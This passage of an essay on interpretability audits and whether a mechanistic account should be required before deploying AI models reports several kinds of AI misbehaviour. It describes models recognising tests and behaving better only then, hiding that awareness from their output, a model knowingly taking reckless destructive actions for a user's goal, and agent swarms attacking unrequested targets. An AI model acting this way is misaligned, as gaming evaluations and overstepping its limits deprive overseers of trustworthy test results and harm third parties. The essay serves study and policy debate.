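In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn such tasks using representation theory, a branch of algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, based on how the rearrangements divide into groups. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them.

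Wu and colleagues also tested understanding strictly, by turning the explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. Using their own explanation, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained on the five-object task, but they could not prove any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Researchers had studied those explanations carefully and supported them with experiments, so an evaluator in 2023 might well have accepted the first one.

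In their survey, Barez and colleagues find wider problems with the evidence. Researchers often report examples where their method works well and leave out the failures. Many do not compare their tools with simpler alternatives, and different groups use incompatible measures. Barez and colleagues describe the belief that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested". Researchers have often shown that they can find and change parts of a model, but they have no agreed way to tell how much of a model somebody understands.

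### Looking inside models before release

Anthropic has used interpretability in several pre-release audits. The clearest result came from its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Nanda and colleagues report that the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

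A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference as a rough direction for awareness of being tested. When they reran the tests with this direction subtracted from the model's activity, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. A direction from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had put far more effort into.

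The 8% figure is hard to interpret because altering a model's activity can also damage it in other ways. Nanda and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to tell whether such a change comes from reduced awareness or from side effects. The awareness explanation would be much stronger if subtracting random directions of the same size left the rate near zero.

Anthropic used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. In the audit, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not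 mention this in its output.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could in principle settle on misleading ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. They also found that AI agents with the tool were better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned than agents without it. But Barez and colleagues cite a result in which activation oracles, a related tool, gave such agents no clear advantage over testing behaviour alone.

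In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model what counts as destructive would do little to fix the problem.

The audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of test transcripts in which Anthropic found such signs:

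| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The other results still mean roughly what they seem to mean if the model is only slightly more careful in tests, but they could be worthless if it hides serious faults. The Sonnet 4.5 audit at least produced a numerical estimate of this effect, although an uncertain one.

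Anthropic released all these models. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), however, only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, and the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards against misuse. The audits changed how the company interpreted its test results, but there is no public sign that they stopped a release. Events outside the laboratory had a more visible effect on its judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents.

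Interpretability may have contributed indirectly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team has put significant effort into investigating such incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei's 2025 essay compared the goal of interpretability to a medical scan. He wanted a scan of models with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Anthropic aimed for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on researchers having a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years of the essay.

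Amodei feared that this would be too late, because he thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work. But he opposed requiring companies to scan their models at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require. Hubinger had faced the same difficulty two years earlier. Amodei proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability. He also proposed that democracies use export controls to gain a lead of a year or two, and said they could use part of that time to improve interpretability.

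With 2027 only weeks away, nobody has shown that the target is within reach. Part of the difficulty is measuring progress. Suppose researchers plant 20 faults in test models and auditors find 16 of them. Their detection rate is 80%, but only for faults that people knew how to plant. A fault that develops by itself during training may be harder to find, and researchers cannot count the ones they have missed. Anthropic had run a test like this before Amodei wrote his essay. Several teams found the planted fault, but only some of them used interpretability productively.

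Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the preceding year, Lindsey wrote, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment they do not express in words.

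One reason he gives is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, its developer depends more on examining its internals. Interpretability has therefore become more useful to Anthropic while the team has put less weight on a complete explanation.

### Can interpretability give strong assurance?

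Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they were disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards fully reverse-engineering a model. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had improved how accurately these reconstructed a model's activity. But they could not say how accurate the autoencoders needed to be, or what they could learn about the model from a smaller error.

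The team learned more by trying to use the features. It had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends choosing a practical task that tracks a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and judging the work by whether it succeeds at the task. It still wants ambitious research to continue, as one bet among several.

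Neel Nanda, who leads the team, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda says models contain "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and he sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of this to give the robust guarantees that some people want. But he thinks the field has already produced useful safety tools and can produce many more.

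Amodei and Nanda disagree less than this suggests. Amodei asked for a high probability of finding problems, not a proof that there are none, and a method that misses some problems can still be worth having, as a medical scan can be even if it misses some tumours. They mainly disagree about how reliable interpretability can become, particularly for a model that might be hiding something.

Barez and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Researchers always have limited evidence, and several explanations can fit it equally well, as happened with the networks that learned rearrangements. A capable model might also learn to spread a computation across many parts or disguise it, especially if its developers publish or deploy the tools they use to inspect it. Better tools could then lead to models that are harder to read. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one safeguard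 among several.

Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that neural networks may be much easier to read than most people think. Other researchers responded with praise and scepticism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right, researchers should be able to explain a much larger share of a model's behaviour and predict the effect of changing its parts. They would still have to show that the part they had not read was harmless.

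## What would justify requiring a mechanism before deployment?

Researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does, so a strict requirement to explain the mechanism before deployment would block nearly every new model, though a lenient one would block hardly any. Whether such a requirement is justified depends on how much explanation it demands and whether it would prevent enough harm to justify the delay.

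### Three strengths of the norm

The most lenient version of this requirement would have a developer locate the source of a gain by ablation. Shazeer's gated layers would have met it in 2020, because his comparisons showed that most of the gain came from the gate. Many developers already run such tests.

A stricter version would require an account that predicts where the gain will fail. With such an account, the Royal Navy would have known that limes were a poor substitute for lemons. The theory of learning rates comes close to this standard. The theory about a transformer's depth would meet it only in part, because it explains why written reasoning helps with long chains of dependent steps but not why it helped GPT-3 so much with a simple coin problem.

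The strictest version would require the developer to explain every computation that bears on safety. No developer of a large language model can do this today. Hubinger's proposal would require developers to explain more as their models became more dangerous.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a norm stricter than ablation rests on four premises:

1. Some failures cannot be undone.
2. Tests cannot cover the conditions in which those failures would occur.
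3. A mechanistic account would reveal them.
4. Waiting for the account costs less than the harm it avoids.

The claim that some failures cannot be undone is the easiest to defend. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast, and some of the damage would be repairable, but nobody could simply switch such a swarm off.

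Whether people can undo a failure also affects how they should learn about it. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows this with a model of two periods. Suppose using a technology brings a benefit worth 1 in each period. With probability μ it is harmful and also does damage worth 4 in each period, and full use in the first period reveals whether it is. If people can withdraw a harmful technology after the first period, the expected value of using it is:

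(1 − 4μ) + (1 − μ) = 2 − 5μ

If they cannot withdraw it, the damage continues:

(1 − 4μ) + (1 − 4μ) = 2 − 8μ

Full use is better than no use if μ is below 40% in the first case and below 25% in the second. When people cannot withdraw the technology, starting on a small scale is also better unless μ is below about 14%. The premise therefore supports more caution about a model whose weights anyone can download than about one a company can withdraw overnight.

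Tests are a better guide to real use for some gains than for others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Releasing a system can also change the conditions in which people use it. A self-driving car might drive a million miles safely in tests, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. Testers can search deliberately for failures or randomise their simulations, but they still have to assume that real use will resemble the tests. That assumption is reasonable for an optimiser such as Muon, but much weaker for an AI agent that strangers will try to misuse.

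The weakest claim is that a mechanistic account would reveal the failures. An explanation of why a model improved may have nothing to do with its flaws. Interpretability research on a model's own computations has found some problems, but nobody knows what share it misses. Dalrymple and colleagues offer an encouraging precedent: about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper engineering theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison does not separate the effect of theory from that of better materials and inspection, and a bridge has far fewer parts to explain than a language model.

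The strict norm could also hold back the models researchers need to satisfy it, if Pachocki is right that they will probably need more powerful AI to develop a theory of generalisation. LeCun similarly told Rahimi that theory tends to follow practical use. A developer could restrict such a model to research inside the company, but an agent can do harm there too.

### A simple decision rule

The premise about costs calls for numbers. As an illustration, suppose a developer has a model ready and is deciding whether to study it for longer. Waiting is worthwhile if:

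p × q × (1 − r) × L > b × t

- p is the chance that the model has a hidden flaw.
- q is the chance that the study finds the flaw, if there is one.
- r is the share of the harm that people could reverse.
- L is the loss if the flaw causes harm.
- b is the benefit of having the model for a month.
- t is the delay in months.

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids on average, and the right side is the benefit people lose by waiting. The rule assumes that an undiscovered flaw always causes harm and that the developer fixes any flaw it finds. L and b must be in the same unit.

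Suppose p is 0.02, q is 0.3, b is 10 and t is 3, so waiting costs 30. If L is 1,000 and people could reverse 90% of the harm, the harm avoided is:

0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.6

The developer should release the model. If L is 10,000 and nobody could reverse any of the harm, the result is:

0.02 × 0.3 × 1 × 10,000 = 60

The developer should now wait if q, the study's chance of finding the flaw, is about 30%. Waiting is better only if q is above 15%. At 5%, it would avoid only 10 units of harm. In the first case, releasing is better whatever q is, because even a study that was certain to find the flaw would avoid only 2 units of harm.

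The same numbers help to compare the three strengths of the norm. The table uses the irreversible case and assumes how long each explanation would take:

| What the developer must do | Assumed delay | Cost of delay | Lowest q that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the gain by ablation | 3 days | 1 | 0.5% |
| Predict where the gain will fail | 3 months | 30 | 15% |
| Explain every computation that bears on safety | 10 years | 1,200 | None |

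Ablation takes so little time that even a small chance of finding something justifies it. Even if the full explanation were certain to reveal the flaw, waiting ten years for it would be justified only if L were above 60,000. Many people would put L far higher than that for human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how much risk from AI a society should accept, found that the answer is extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk.

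In reality, q depends on how long the study lasts. Suppose researchers have an 11.2% chance of finding the flaw in each month of study, which gives about 30% over three months. Another month is worthwhile as long as:

200 × (chance they have not found it yet) × 0.112 > 10

Here 200 is p × L in the irreversible case. Waiting one month avoids 22 units of harm, but each later month avoids less, because researchers may already have found the flaw. The best plan is to wait seven months. If researchers had an 80% chance of finding the flaw each month, the best plan would be to wait only two months, since they would almost certainly have found it by then. If they had a 4% chance, the best plan would be not to wait.

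Nobody has measured q for a frontier model, but Amodei thinks it has risen a great deal. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act as coherent agents, and he compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. Even if he is right, researchers could learn a lot about how models behave and still not find a particular flaw within three months.

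### What would people lose by waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people underestimate the harm of delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy if:

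(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the medical benefits, which are as speculative as the risk.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and he notes that he found in earlier work that even very long delays could be justified if those generations count. Haggstrom, discussing Bostrom's paper on his blog, finds its case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

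The argument is also about superintelligence, so it is only a weak objection to a short delay to one model. If a developer holds back a better chatbot for three months, cures for ageing will not necessarily arrive three months later. The forecasters who thought that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days would presumably expect a similar delay to the benefits. But if every developer had to explain every gain, the delays would add up.

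Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have the real system to study. When he varies the speed of safety research, very fast and very slow progress both favour an earlier launch, for the same reasons as in the decision rule. His analysis supports a waiting period before release, but not an open-ended wait for a complete explanation.

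### Wrong explanations

A developer might also find and trust a wrong explanation, as the doctors who prescribed the drugs tested in CAST did. The decision rule leaves out this risk because it assumes a study that misses the flaw does no harm.

Suppose that when there is a flaw, the study finds it 30% of the time but wrongly clears the model 40% of the time. Suppose also that a developer who trusts the explanation skips further tests, which would have had a 50% chance of catching the flaw. The study then improves the overall chance of finding it by only:

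0.3 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.1

In the irreversible case, the harm avoided falls from 60 to 20, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Requiring the explanation in addition to the tests would prevent this loss, although a wrong explanation could still make a company less alert to warning signs after release.

### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that waits may fall behind one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would do better by cooperating. Amodei's November essay, in the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Fully explaining the mechanism behind a capability gain would probably take longer than that.

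Competition can also make waiting less useful. If there is a 60% chance that a rival will soon release a model with the same flaw and cause the same harm, a company that waits prevents only 40% of the expected harm. In the irreversible case, this reduces the harm avoided from 60 to 24, which is less than the benefit lost by delaying. The argument is much stronger for a skill that every good model will have, such as hacking, than for a fault found only in one company's training data.

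Advocates of a slowdown mostly answer that the rule should cover everyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted the leading companies to join any pause and have a credible way to prove that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

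Compliance would be especially hard to prove under a mechanism-first norm. An inspector can check how much computing power a company is using, but checking whether it had met this norm would require a standard for good explanations, which researchers do not yet have. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation before an international agreement may be good. Its version of pacing would control when AI above a specified level of capability is developed. An inspector could judge whether an AI exceeds that level without knowing the mechanism.

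How long a leading country could afford to wait depends on its lead and on how productive its safety research is. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and lets AI capabilities arrive at most 12 months late, about the time a rival would need to catch up. Without further safety research, the last model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous. Researchers would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times:

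log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8

If all the developer's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in all. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the extra year allows 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises:

17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

Gan also finds that a developer could make up for some lost time. In the scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that spends a year on safety can then repeat its original development plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. But customers would get no computing power for 30 months, which few companies could survive without public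 money. If safety research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of study is enough to keep both promises, and customers lose about 4% of the value of five years' service.

These numbers are illustrative, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. Other models of the race assume that it works. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) weighs the advantage of being first against the risk of deploying too early, and treats the rate at which developers learn about safety as always above zero. If researchers learn nothing useful while they wait, a company that delays loses its lead without making anyone safer.

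### Strong models for defence

Defenders may need powerful models before anyone can explain them. Pachocki wants such models to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. These defensive uses raise b, the monthly benefit in the decision rule. If they increased it from 10 to 25, a three-month delay would forgo 75 units of benefit, more than the 60 units of harm it avoids in the irreversible case.

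However, a developer can give a model to defenders without giving it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Limited access provides much of the defensive benefit, which weakens the case for immediate general release. The objection is strongest when attackers are about to get an equally capable model, because defenders then have little time to prepare.

Defenders also need to trust the model. A security team may let it read private code, change important systems and act faster than people can check. With that access, a hidden flaw could do more damage than in an ordinary chatbot, so the need for defence raises L as well as b. Pachocki therefore wants defensive models to be aligned as well as powerful.

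### AI that helps to build its successors

Mistakes could be harder to reverse if AI improves itself. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He warned that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

That month, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy systems (Fortune, 2026). Agents already handled much of the troubleshooting for researchers, but people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents completed.

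If a flawed model helps to design or train its successors, it could pass on the flaw, and withdrawing the original would no longer solve the problem. Suppose L is 10,000 and people could normally reverse 90% of the harm. Waiting avoids only 6 units of harm, so the developer should release the model. If the model's role in research reduces the reversible share to 30%, waiting avoids 42 units and becomes worthwhile:

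0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 42

A norm that applied only to public release would come too late to govern internal use, because the company could already have used the model to build the next one.

Automated research could also weaken the case for waiting by making safety research more productive. Pachocki says that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to general AI progress. For example, reasoning models made it possible to monitor a chain of thought. More capable AI might find flaws that people miss, which would raise q, or find them sooner, which would shorten the delay. But researchers would then depend on explanations from the kind of system they are trying to understand, so they would need an independent way to check those explanations.

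Self-improvement strengthens the case for studying a model before using it in research more than the case for studying it before selling it. It does not give researchers a way to explain capability gains, and faster progress leaves them less time to look for an explanation.

### Staged release, limited use and readable methods

Laboratory study cannot reveal a flaw that appears only when people use a model. Gans calls learning from use "learning by doing" and contrasts it with learning that needs only time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and find that adoption should be gradual. Staged release combines the two approaches, because people learn from a small amount of use before allowing more.

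*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes that a regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and move the cap as it learns more. The regulator chooses the cap based on how fast it would go itself, given what it knows. The company may know more than the regulator, but it may ignore some of the harm to others or stand to gain more from success. If even such a company chooses to go slower than the cap, it probably has a good reason, so the regulator can let it.

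In the paper's model, gradual release under a regulator's cap provably gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's. This supports gradual release without a mechanistic account. The result assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, and early use is still dangerous if a single failure would be catastrophic.

A staged rule can also depend on test results instead of a date. In another of Bostrom's models, a system with a risk x of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test with probability x. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 80%. If it passes three tests, the probability that it is the more dangerous kind falls to:

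0.2³ / (0.2³ + 0.9³) ≈ 1%

If the alternatives were 10% and 20%, the probability that it was the more dangerous kind would fall only from 50% to 41%. Tests like these can rule out a terrible system without showing that a system is safe. Bostrom adds that they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

A developer can also limit where and how long a system operates. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period and shutting it down unless it passes another check. They also recommend monitors that look for signs that the system has left the conditions its developers assumed. Some systems would need a safe backup, since switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous. These limits make a larger share of any harm reversible, so the developer needs less evidence before release.

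A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a simple, readable method where it works nearly as well as an opaque one, as Google did with the program that assigns jobs in its data centres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that a computer can verify. They note that this may be hard for a complicated skill. For example, nobody has written down a recipe for playing chess well that is about as short as the rules of the game.

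### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to prove that a system will not cause certain harms, even if nobody understands how the system works. They call this guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

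For example, a company might use AI to design DNA sequences. The world model would describe how a molecule's structure affects its ability to cause disease. The specification would set a limit on the risk of harm, and the verifier would reject any sequence whose risk it could not show to be below that limit. The company would need to understand the biology well, but not how the AI designed the sequence.

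The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a plan of n steps is safe in the model, the chance that it is safe in reality is at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. A short task in a controlled setting is therefore much easier to guarantee than an agent's work over several months.

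One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions, but theirs at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might be as unreadable as the rest of its network, so people might not be able to use it in a proof.

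Writing the specification is also difficult. Engineers can define a vehicle collision, but harmful advice is much harder to define because whether it does harm depends on the person and what happens next. If a developer substitutes something easier to measure, a capable system may satisfy the measure and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that these problems are serious, but point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do.

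In 2024 the proofs took too much expert labour for most software, but Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do much of this work. Building good world models is also hard. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models of their surroundings in a form a computer can verify, and update them as conditions change. Researchers have built only parts of such a system.

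Guaranteed safe AI has two practical advantages over a mechanism-first norm. A developer can reuse a specification and a world model, so later checks should take less work, whereas a mechanism-first norm may require it to explain each new model from scratch. Rivals who do not trust one another can also check the same proof, which would help with an international agreement.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest much narrower guarantees that could come sooner, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside an approved area. These would limit the damage an unexplained model could do, and nobody would have to prove that the model itself is safe.
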